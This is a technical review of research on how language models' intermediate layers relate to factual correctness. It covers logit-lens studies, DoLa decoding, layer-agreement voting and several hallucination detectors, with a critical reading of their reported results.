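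Within TruthfulQA, answers emerged at different layers depending on topic. In Qwen2.5-7B, answers in the "Logical Falsehood" category emerged at layer 22.1 of 28 on average, while every answer in history, psychology and weather emerged at layer 28. Gao interprets this as a spectrum from facts a model can compute to facts it has memorized.

The logical category includes questions such as "Are all dogs dogs?" and "Is a dog always a dog?", whose answers open with "Yes" or "No". The form of these questions makes both words likely, so layer 22 may be where the model detects a yes-or-no question. An average of exactly 28.0 in the history category means that no correct answer there reached the top ten before layer 28, and a model that had learned no history would get the same score.

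Results on the MMLU exam do not fit the spectrum well. Of 1,200 correct answers, 98.2% were absent until the final layer. The share was highest for science and mathematics, at 99.1%, although these subjects have the most answers a model could compute. Gao presumably tracked the wording of the answers instead of their letters, which usually become the top prediction earlier, and a model can know an answer without starting its response with the exam's wording.

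### Splitting the questions by the model's answer

Whether facts really emerge late depends on what the model answered. Two yes-or-no distinctions give four groups.

| Model's answer | Correct token before the final layer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | in the top ten | the answer was readable early |
| Right | absent | the answer emerged late |
| Wrong | in the top ten | the answer was present but lost |
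| Wrong | absent | the model never retrieved the answer |

Only the second row supports late crystallization, but Gao's share adds the second and fourth rows together. The published figures allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Qwen2.5-7B preferred the true option on 22% of the questions, and 14% of the correct answers appeared early. If all the early answers belonged to questions it got right, only 36% of its right answers emerged late. If none did, all of them emerged late. A headline figure of 86% is compatible with anything in between. (The calculation is approximate because choosing among written options is not the same as producing an answer.)

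In Mistral-7B, the first token of the correct answer appeared before the final layer on 73% of questions, but the model preferred the true option on only 20%. So on more than half of all questions, the correct token appeared early and the model still preferred a false option. Some of these tokens will be opening words that true and false answers share. Seeing the correct token early is a poor sign that the model will answer correctly.

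The answers would have to be split again for each prompt, because the prompt affects how many are right. In *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), Mistral-7B chose the true option 32% of the time when six worked examples preceded each TruthfulQA question. Training has an effect too. Gao found that the share of late answers fell from 85.9% to 37.3% in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Gao suggests that this training changes how facts crystallize, but it may just make the model more likely to give the answers the test counts as correct.

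The split also needs a comparison group of false answers that the model actually gives. If those appear as late as the true ones, lateness would be a general feature of how the model produces answers and would not help to tell knowledge from error.

### DoLa: favouring tokens that rise late

If facts emerge late, favouring tokens whose probability rises in the later layers could improve a model's answers. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a decoding method, a rule for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. Its example is the capital of Washington State, Olympia. The better-known Seattle has a high probability at every layer, presumably because it fits the sentence, while Olympia's probability grows in the later layers. Subtracting an early layer's prediction should therefore lower Seattle's score more than Olympia's.

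The method first picks the early layer. Write $q_\ell$ for the probabilities that the logit lens gives at layer $\ell$, $q_L$ for the final ones, and $\mathcal{J}$ for the set of candidate layers. The program chooses the candidate whose prediction differs most from the final one:

$$M = \arg\max_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \text{JSD}(q_L \,\|\, q_j)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

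$$\text{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each token $v$ then gets the score

$$F(v) = \log \frac{q_L(v)}{q_M(v)}$$

and a softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. Tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability are excluded, since otherwise a very unlikely token could win just by rising from almost nothing.

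Suppose there are three possible tokens and two candidate layers (the numbers are invented).

| Token | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Final layer | After the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Olympia | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Layer 8 diverges from the final layer by 0.11 bits and layer 16 by 0.02 bits, so the program picks layer 8. From layer 8 to the final layer, Olympia's probability rises fourfold, while Seattle's falls by a sixth. Olympia leads after the contrast.

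The contrast can reverse the order of two tokens only if the ratio of the wrong token's probability to the right one's is higher at the early layer than at the final layer. Here that ratio, Seattle to Olympia, is 6 at layer 8 and 1.25 at the final layer. If layer 8 had given both cities the same probability, however small, Seattle would still lead after the contrast.

Chuang and colleagues report that, on the original LLaMA models, the method raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. It also led LLaMA-33B to correct its date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 2 August 1776.

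### Which layer the program picks

Chuang and colleagues expected the best layer to vary from token to token. They recorded which layer of LLaMA-7B differed most from the final one as the model read news text. For names, it was layer 0 (the word embeddings before any processing) in 36% of cases and one of layers 22 to 30 in 58%. For other tokens, it was layer 0 in 76% of cases. This supports the view that predictions of names change late, but it doesn't show that the changes make the predictions more accurate.

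Gao ran the method on Qwen2.5-7B with TruthfulQA and found that it selected layer 0 or 1 almost every time, with an average of 0.95. The selected layer was unrelated to the layer at which the correct answer emerged (r = −0.06). The method was therefore comparing the finished prediction with one that had received almost no processing, rather than with one from just before a fact appeared.

That comparison may be enough. When Chuang and colleagues always used layer 0 in LLaMA-7B, accuracy at picking the one true option rose from 25.6% to 31.6%. The full method, which chose among the upper half of the layers on this test, reached 32.2%. Nearly all of the gain on this measure was therefore possible without information about where facts emerge.

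### Do the gains hold in other models?

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, trying several sets of candidate layers and exclusion thresholds for each model. Each figure below is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model ranked the one true option highest.

| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% |
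| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% | 25% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% |

The tenth, Qwen 2 7B, gained or lost about two points depending on which baseline is used, since the paper's main table and appendix give different ones. On FACTOR, which tests whether a model can pick the true continuation of a news text, only Llama 1 improved by more than about a point, and Pythia got worse. The original result was real but doesn't carry over to most newer models.

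Part of the original gain also came from how the score was calculated. Chuang and colleagues mention in an appendix that they left out the final softmax on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because the results were better without it. On one measure, the share of probability a model gives to all the true options together, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's score from 40.6 to 63.8% without the softmax, but only to 52.2% with it.

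Da Silva and colleagues traced the difference to answer length. The program scores an option by adding up the scores of its tokens. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so extra tokens cannot raise the total. Without the softmax, the scores were all positive, so each extra token raised the total. In TruthfulQA, the longest option is often the true one. When the researchers made all of Llama 1's final-layer scores positive and added 20 to each, without contrasting layers, the same measure rose from 40.6% to 61.5%. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* introduced a newer version of the test that pairs each true answer with one false answer, of similar length where possible.

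Da Silva and colleagues also tested the premise itself, using the logit lens on TruthfulQA to follow the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. In the models they examined, both stayed low for most of the network and then began to rise sharply at the same layer. OLMo already showed this pattern early in training, after 100 billion tokens. Because true and false answers become readable together in the late layers, subtracting an early layer gives little help in choosing between them. Kim, Yoo and Oh found much the same with the tuned lens on other multiple-choice tests. These results don't explain why Llama 1 and Pythia improved, and the researchers found no difference in architecture that would account for it.

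Gao argues that how late correct answers emerge still predicts whether DoLa or contrastive activation addition (CAA) suits a model better. CAA adds a direction, calculated from pairs of truthful and untruthful prompts, to the model's internal state. Relative to the baseline, accuracy rose by 25% with DoLa and 15% with CAA in Qwen2.5-7B, by 2% and 34% in Llama-3.1-8B, and by 11% and 32% in Mistral-7B. Gao proposes that DoLa works better than CAA when more than about 80% of correct answers don't appear until the final layer.

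Pythia has the highest share of late answers and gained from DoLa in the replication, which fits the proposal. But only one of Gao's three models is above the threshold, and the difference between the two methods on that model is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Gao is also incorrect that DoLa's advantage over CAA increases steadily with the share of late answers. In order of that share, the advantage is −21 points for Mistral, −32 for Llama and +10 for Qwen.

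## Scoring answers by how far the layers agree

Layer agreement can help check an answer whose truth is in doubt, because it compares the intermediate layers only with the answer the model gives, whereas following the correct answer through the layers requires knowing it in advance. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses layer agreement to decide how much weight to give a piece of written reasoning. Several detectors from 2026 also use every layer but measure other things, such as how uncertain each layer is.

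### A vote weighted by agreement

Xie and colleagues first had Llama-2-7B reason in writing about logic puzzles. They trained a probe on every layer at every reasoning step to predict whether a puzzle's proposition was true. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, but at the last two steps, probes on middle layers did better than probes on later ones. The later layers may therefore not have used all the information in the middle layers. The researchers took such inconsistency between layers as a possible sign of an unreliable answer.

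Their score, internal consistency, measures how much the layers agree under the logit lens at the token where the model states its final answer. Like the confusion score for image classifiers, it does not depend on the order of the layers.

The experiments tested Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8×7B on four true-or-false datasets. In BoolQ the model answers questions about a passage, in CoinFlip it works out whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, and in PrOntoQA and ProofWriter it makes three-step deductions. Almost every question comes with the facts needed to answer it, so a wrong answer is usually a mistake in reading or reasoning rather than a confabulation.

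For each question, the model wrote 40 reasoning paths with some randomness in the choice of words. Ordinary self-consistency takes a majority vote over the final answers. The weighted version adds up the internal consistency of the paths that lead to each answer and chooses the answer with the larger sum.

In one PrOntoQA puzzle, the rules imply that Polly, a "jompus", is not "amenable". Mistral-7B's highest-scoring path (0.875) follows the rules to the right answer. Its lowest-scoring path (0.656) uses a made-up rule, that jompuses are impuses, and gets the answer wrong. Weighting votes by scores this similar can change the result only when the vote is close. If every right path scored 0.875 and every wrong one 0.656, the right answer would need 18 of the 40 votes to win, compared with 21 in an unweighted vote. The effect will usually be smaller, because these are the highest and lowest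 scores for that puzzle.

### Correcting a layer that always answers "True"

A layer can match the final answer because it favors one answer on every question. On PrOntoQA, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% regardless of the question. Without a correction for this bias, the layer would have agreed with every final "True" and disagreed with every final "False", whether or not the answer was correct.

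Xie and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each layer. For every question in a dataset, they divided the layer's probability of "True" by its combined probability of "True" and "False". They used the median of these shares as the threshold and counted the layer as answering "True" only when its share was at or above it. If the shares on four questions are 0.91, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.98, the median is 0.945, so the layer now counts as answering "False" to the first two.

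The correction makes each layer answer "True" to about half the questions. This suits the test because the researchers balanced the datasets so that half the propositions were true. If 80% were true, every layer would be wrong on at least 30% of the questions. The correction also needs a batch of similar questions, so someone with a single question would have to use thresholds from other questions. With only two possible answers, a layer that carries no information about the question still agrees with the final answer about half the time, so a score of 0.656 is not far above the roughly 0.5 that uninformative layers would produce.

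The bias towards "True" also appears in models other than Llama-2. Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, asked newer Llama and Qwen models to judge whether statements were true. Words such as "True" tended to rise in rank earlier than words such as "False", whatever the statement. A verdict of "False" may therefore settle later than one of "True" even when the model is equally sure of both.

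### How much the weighting adds

Xie and colleagues report improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points over greedy decoding, in which the model writes one path and always takes the most probable token. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four datasets, after the researchers also balanced the final predictions between "True" and "False".

| Model | Greedy | Plain vote | Vote using output margin | Vote weighted by agreement |
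|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6% | 61.8% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.8% | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.6% |

Much of the gain comes from voting. Agreement adds 0.6 to 1.7 points over a plain vote on the same number of paths. It also beats the output margin, the difference between the final probabilities of the top two tokens, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, though the margin needs only the last layer. When the researchers instead prompted the models to break each problem into smaller questions, the margin did slightly better than agreement in three of the four models.

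Giving some layers more weight than others, with weights learned from labelled examples, raised the averages by another 0.5 to 1.4 points. Weights learned on PrOntoQA alone gave the same averages, so they carried over to the other datasets. But all four datasets have the same two answers, and Llama-2-7B answered PrOntoQA at close to chance. Weights learned from such answers probably reflect how well the logit lens decodes "True" and "False" at each layer, which would carry over whether or not the model knew anything.

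### Uncertainty at every layer

Agreement reduces each layer to a yes or a no. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, instead record how undecided each layer is. Their detector works as follows:

1. The program runs the model once over a question together with an answer.
2. At every layer, it takes three vectors: the output of the attention block, the output of the feed-forward block, and the running state after both have been added.
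3. It passes each vector through the logit lens to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
4. It reduces each set of probabilities to a single number, the entropy.
5. It joins the numbers from all layers into one list and passes the list to a small neural network, which has learned from labelled examples to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the tokens:

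$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

With four possible tokens, the entropy is 2 bits if each has a probability of 0.25 and about 0.24 bits if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so its list contains 84 entropies, three per layer. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and a list of 126.

The entropy does not depend on which token is most likely. If one layer gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.97 and the next gives "Paris" 0.97, both entropies are low even though the answer has changed. TriLens can therefore detect when a layer is certain, but it does not directly measure whether the layers agree.

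Yang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of four question-answering datasets, half right and half wrong, and trained a separate detector for each dataset and model. The figures are AUROCs on the 20% of examples they held back.

| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD2 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.924 | 0.810 |
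| Llama-3-8B | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.943 | 0.886 |

These scores are high, but the model did not write all of the answers. HaluEval supplies hallucinated answers, which the program feeds to the model instead of having it generate its own. High entropy may then mean only that the model would not have written that text. Detecting a false answer is easier when the model did not write it, at least if the model has learned the fact. The exact score is also uncertain, because the same kind of detector averages 0.91 across the main results and 0.87 in the paper's control experiments.

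### The most informative layer moves

To find which layers carry the signal, Yang and colleagues also scored answers by the entropy of the running state at each layer separately. The table gives the layer with the highest AUROC, with that AUROC in brackets. Layers are numbered from zero.

| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD2 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (layers 0–27) | 21 (0.63) | 4 (0.73) | 27 (0.76) | 27 (0.72) |
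| Llama-3-8B (layers 0–31) | 10 (0.73) | 11 (0.75) | 31 (0.86) | 31 (0.83) |
| Gemma-2-9B (layers 0–41) | 1 (0.70) | 2 (0.75) | 40 (0.79) | 40 (0.80) |

In Qwen, the best layer is layer 4 on SQuAD2 and the last layer on HotpotQA. Suppose a developer decided to trust any answer that settled by layer $N$, and set $N$ to the layer where right and wrong answers differ most. They would choose a layer near the bottom of the network using SQuAD2 and the top layer using HotpotQA. Expressing $N$ as a fraction of the model's depth would not help, since the best layer moves from 15% to 100% of the depth within one model. The table covers entropy rather than settling, and some of the peaks may be shallow, so it doesn't directly test such a rule. It does show that a cut-off chosen on one dataset needs to be checked on others.

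The early peaks are also hard to explain as recall. At layer 1, Gemma has completed only two of its 42 layers, and in the usual account of retrieval it has barely begun to build a description of the subject. A difference between right and wrong answers this early more likely comes from their wording or length. Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference appears early when the answer depends on a supplied passage and late when the model must rely on memory, as on TriviaQA. SQuAD2 fits that pattern, but HotpotQA does not, since they count it among the datasets with passages and its best layers are the last or next to last in all three models.

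### Measuring turns, or choosing one layer

Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, measures how far the model's state turns between one layer and the next. After rescaling the states, the program computes the cosine distance for each pair of neighbouring layers:

$$\delta_\ell = 1 - \frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell-1}}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert \, \lVert h_{\ell-1} \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the two states point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A small network combines these distances with a summary of the states and the change in that summary since the previous token. It gives each token a risk, and the program averages the risks over the answer. A state can change direction while the top-ranked token stays the same, so a large distance does not necessarily mean a flip.

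On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.755 on TruthfulQA and 0.746 on HaluEval. On TruthfulQA, it scored 0.701 using only the distances and 0.672 using only the states. But the test set was only 15% of TruthfulQA, about 123 questions. If half the answers were wrong, a 95% interval around 0.755 would run from about 0.67 to 0.84. Semantic entropy, a method that generates five answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.741, which is within that range.

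Shuffling the layers lowered the AUROC to 0.583, which Badu treats as evidence that their order matters. But 0.583 is well below the score for the states alone, and shuffling leaves most of the information in the states intact. A detector retrained on shuffled layers should have been able to use that information. The drop may show only that a detector trained on one order fails when it receives another.

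Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, train a probe on the full state from a single layer. Trying every layer is expensive, so they choose one by its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how the states of different answers vary. For each answer's state, the program finds the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the intrinsic dimension is $d$, the estimator assumes that

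$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}$$

In one dimension, half the ratios should exceed 2, while in ten dimensions only about one in a thousand should. The program finds the $d$ that best fits the observed ratios. Usually $d$ peaks in the middle layers, and it often rises again to a higher peak near the output. Wang and colleagues use the first peak unless $d$ then climbs steadily to a higher value over the next few layers. They suggest that the peak they choose reflects meaning and the one near the output reflects wording.

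They read each state at the end of the answer's first sentence. These are the AUROCs at the chosen layer:

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.858 | 0.850 |
| SQuAD | 0.890 | 0.877 |
| HotpotQA | 0.829 | 0.815 |
| TriviaQA | 0.878 | 0.881 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.921 | 0.921 |

The selection rule makes little difference. Training a probe on every layer and choosing the one with the lowest error on validation data gives the same average for Llama, 0.875, and nearly the same for Mistral, 0.866 instead of 0.869. The position in the answer at which the program reads the state matters far more. Llama's average was only 0.725 when the state was read at the last token of the whole answer, because the model often repeated or contradicted itself after answering.

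The best layer for these probes also varies between datasets, but it is in the middle of the network even on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, where TriLens found the most informative entropies near the output. The most informative layer therefore depends on the signal the detector uses as well as on the dataset.

### Is the last layer's confidence enough?

Reading every layer is worthwhile only if it adds information beyond the model's final probabilities. Yang and colleagues' main comparison makes output confidence look weak. In Llama-3-8B, the output entropy, averaged over the length of the answer, gives an AUROC of 0.67 on HotpotQA and 0.59 on TriviaQA. But the best single layer on both datasets is the last, layer 31, whose entropy gives 0.86 and 0.83. The output stage turns that layer's state into the model's own probabilities, so the two measures presumably use different positions in the text.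 TriLens improves on the layer 31 results by only 0.08 and 0.05, compared with nearly 0.3 over the averaged output entropy.

| Method | Model and test | Method's AUROC | Output entropy's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens | Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.943 | 0.864 |
| TriLens | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.886 | 0.834 |
| TriLens | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.924 | 0.760 |
| TriLens | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.720 |
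| Prediction of Prediction | Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.755 | 0.542 |
| Prediction of Prediction | Llama-3-8B, HaluEval | 0.746 | 0.521 |
| Layer selection | Llama-3.1-8B, five datasets | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Layer selection | Mistral-7B, five datasets | 0.869 | 0.756 |

All three beat output entropy, but unlike entropy, they were trained on labelled answers. A fairer comparison is with a detector trained on the last layer alone. Badu tested one of matched size on TruthfulQA, and it reached 0.664, so the other layers did help in that experiment. Jiang and colleagues made no such comparison for the support vector machine they trained on probability curves.

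The advantage is less dependable for models that reason at length. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, tested three such models on science, mathematics and route-planning problems. The size and angle of the changes between layers predicted correct answers with average AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.67, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for three measures of output confidence. But the results for size and angle varied widely between models and subjects, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.14.

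On true-or-false statements, a classifier trained on a strong model's layers may be only slightly more accurate than the model itself. Lee and Yoshinaga tracked the scores of six groups of words, such as "True", "Yes" and "No", through the layers and trained a classifier on them. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier judged 90.7% of statements correctly, and the model itself judged 90.0% correctly. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 73.9% and 50.8%.

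### Datasets the detector has not seen

A detector trained and tested on the same dataset may learn patterns specific to that dataset. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a clear example in RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. In one of its three tasks, the model describes data supplied in a structured format called JSON. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of those answers, compared with 52% and 46% on the other two tasks. A rule that flags every answer to the JSON task and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. A leading detector, ReDeEP, scored 0.73 overall, but only 0.40 to 0.64 within individual tasks.

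When Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, the overall AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar drop. Its detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.72 on the benchmark used for training and 0.43 on two others. F1 combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of warnings that are right.

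TriLens did much better. Yang and colleagues trained it on each of their four datasets and tested it on the other three. Its AUROC averaged 0.848, compared with 0.907 when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Differences in the tests may partly explain why it did better than the earlier failures. SAPLMA, an older detector that uses full internal states, averaged 0.678 in Yang and colleagues' transfer tests but only 0.55 when Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD. The four datasets in the TriLens study all contain short answers to questions, and if their wrong answers share some feature of wording, a detector could learn that feature on one dataset and use it on the others.

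There is less evidence for the other methods. The score of Badu's detector fell from 0.755 to 0.721 on FaithDial, a set of conversations. Badu also lists results on other models as transfer, but Qwen2.5-7B has four fewer layers than Llama-3-8B, so a detector built for one can't run unchanged on the other. Wang and colleagues trained a new probe for every dataset and did not test any probe on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. Lee and Yoshinaga held back one topic at a time, such as cities. This is a stricter test than a random split, but the held-back statements have the same form as the training statements.

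### Settling compared with the rest of the profile

Yang and colleagues also tested a measure that tracks settling much more closely. At each layer, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that layer's probabilities and the final ones, the same quantity that DoLa uses to choose a layer. The divergence stays large until the layer's prediction approaches the final one, so the divergences across all layers show how the answer settles. They trained the same kind of network on these divergences, on TriLens's entropies, and on both together.

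| Dataset | Distance to final layer | Entropies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.762 | 0.914 | 0.916 |
| SQuAD2 | 0.854 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| HotpotQA | 0.893 | 0.943 | 0.942 |
| TriviaQA | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.886 |

The distances carry information about correctness, especially on TriviaQA, where they score within 0.02 of the entropies. But adding them to the entropies changes the average score by less than 0.001, so the way an answer settles adds almost nothing here to the information in the layers' uncertainty. The distances did worst on HaluEval because the intermediate layers had already converged on the final prediction for both right and wrong answers. Including the divergence between the attention and feed-forward blocks' predictions within the same layer raised the AUROC by only 0.001 on average.

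The direction of the relationship is also inconsistent. Xie and colleagues found that right answers go with more agreement, which usually means earlier settling, but Chen and colleagues found that later settling goes with higher accuracy. Their correlation averaged 0.69, not far above the 0.61 for the best measure of output confidence or the 0.59 for preferring shorter responses. It was negative in two of the 32 combinations of model and test, and reached −0.66 in one of them.

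Both results can be true, because the two measures cover different tokens. Internal consistency is measured only at the token that gives the answer, while Chen and colleagues count every token in the response. Tokens that follow an operator such as "=" tend to settle late, unlike function words. A response with more calculation and less filler will therefore have more late-settling tokens, even if the layers agree on its final answer from early on.

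## When the model holds the right answer and gives a wrong one

Layers can disagree because the model has no fact to recall, or because later layers replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) deliberately produced the second case by giving language models examples with false labels. They found that answers read from the middle layers were often more accurate than the final answers. They took the term "overthinking" from the work on image classifiers with early exits.

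### False examples in the prompt

The researchers used 14 datasets of short texts for a model to classify, for instance by sentiment or topic. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new text. In one version, all the labels were right. In the other, the researchers permuted the labels consistently within each prompt, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They ran 1,000 prompts per dataset on 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters, and used a median threshold, taken from earlier work, to correct each layer's bias towards particular labels.

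With 40 examples, the permuted labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, by 28 percentage points. On tasks with three or more labels, the model chose the label that the permutation assigned to the text's true class twice as often after 40 examples as with none. To make these errors consistently, it has to identify the correct class internally.

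Under the logit lens, accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the examples had true or false labels. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. After that, accuracy rose with true labels and fell with false ones. The table shows average accuracy with false labels for the whole model and after the researchers removed either the late layers or only one kind of block within them.

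| Model | Whole model | No late layers | No late attention | No late feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the effect is clear in GPT-J, weaker in GPT2-XL and indistinguishable from noise in GPT-NeoX. The effect also appears in Llama-2-7B, which was more accurate at layer 19 than at its last layer on all 14 datasets.

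For GPT-J, removing the late layers is the same as reading the answer at layer 16. The ten-point difference means that at least a tenth of all answers were right at that layer and wrong at the end. These answers settle late because they flip after layer 16, but missing knowledge doesn't cause the flip. A rule that treated late settling as a sign of guessing would misclassify them.

Two different answers were available inside the network, and the model gave the later one. This holds even if the wrong answers aren't really errors, on the grounds that a model trained to continue text ought to follow the pattern in front of it. The right answers in the middle layers seem to have relied on the meanings of the words "positive" and "negative", which the model had learned in training. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" in a control experiment,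 the middle layers no longer did better than chance.

### The heads that copy the labels

An attention block has several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier positions in its own way. Since removing late attention helped GPT-J as much as removing whole layers, Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that copy labels from similar examples. In their toy dataset, a prompt might label "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport". When the model reaches "beet", such a head attends to "sport" after each vegetable and makes "sport" more likely as the next word.

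They scored every head by where its attention goes. Write $a_i$ for the attention from the new text to the label of example $i$, and $K$ for the number of labels:

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i \text{ in same class}} a_i \; - \; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \text{ in other classes}} a_i$$

A head scores high if it attends to the labels of examples from the same class as the new text and not to the other labels. High scores were rare in early layers and became common around the layer where the accuracy curves separate.

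The researchers then set the output of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. This closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, averaged over the 14 datasets, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were right. Removing five random heads barely helped. The selected heads also raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets of heads. The researchers had chosen the heads using only the toy dataset, so the same heads copy labels in quite different tasks.

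More than half of the gap remained. Other components may also copy labels, and setting a head to zero can lower accuracy by disturbing the layers after it. The experiment covers only classification with many false examples, an unusual kind of prompt.

### One answer in several spellings

When later layers copy a false label, the right answer loses its lead. It can also fail to reach the top rank while still having most of the probability, if that probability is divided among several tokens. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied this at the model's output. For each question, they collected every accepted name of the right answer, added variants with different capitals and spacing, and took the first token of each. This gives a set $S$ of typically 12 to 20 tokens. The probability mass on the right concept is the sum over that set:

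$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} p(v)$$

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a total probability of 0.501 to tokens that could begin that answer, including "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). But the most probable single token was "Mos" (0.312), presumably the start of "Moscow", so a program that always takes the most probable token writes "Mos".

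A settling layer doesn't reflect such totals, because it depends only on the top-ranked token. In the next table, the last column contains rounded real figures, and the other three contain invented ones.

| Token | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| St | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Mos | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

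The top-ranked token changes from "Saint" to "St", back to "Saint" and then to "Mos". The answer therefore flips three times and settles at layer 8, and none of these earlier layers matches the final answer. Two of the flips only change the spelling. "Saint" and "St", the two spellings of the right answer, have a combined probability of about half at every layer, which is always higher than that of "Mos".

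Right answers are affected too. If "Saint" had kept its narrow lead at layer 8, the answer would have settled at layer 7, although the cathedral had been ahead since layer 5. Answers with several common names will therefore seem to settle later than answers with one. A researcher could correct for this by adding up the probabilities of each candidate's spellings at every layer before ranking the candidates. Yeom and colleagues measured the combined probability only at the output, so they don't show how much difference the correction would make.

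### How often the right answer has support

The researchers call a wrong answer a commitment failure if $P_{\text{mass}}$ is at least 0.2 when the model starts its answer. They asked nine instruction-tuned models 3,000 short questions from each of two similar sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that met the threshold but began with a token matching no accepted name.

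| Model | Wrong answers | Passed the 0.2 threshold | Passed, but first token didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The share that passes rises with model size, from 16% to 47%. Larger models make fewer errors, which could raise the share by itself, but the number of commitment failures also rises, from 453 to 777 across the Qwen models and from 401 to 780 across the Llama models. The trend holds at thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 as well. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models "misfire more often on what they know".

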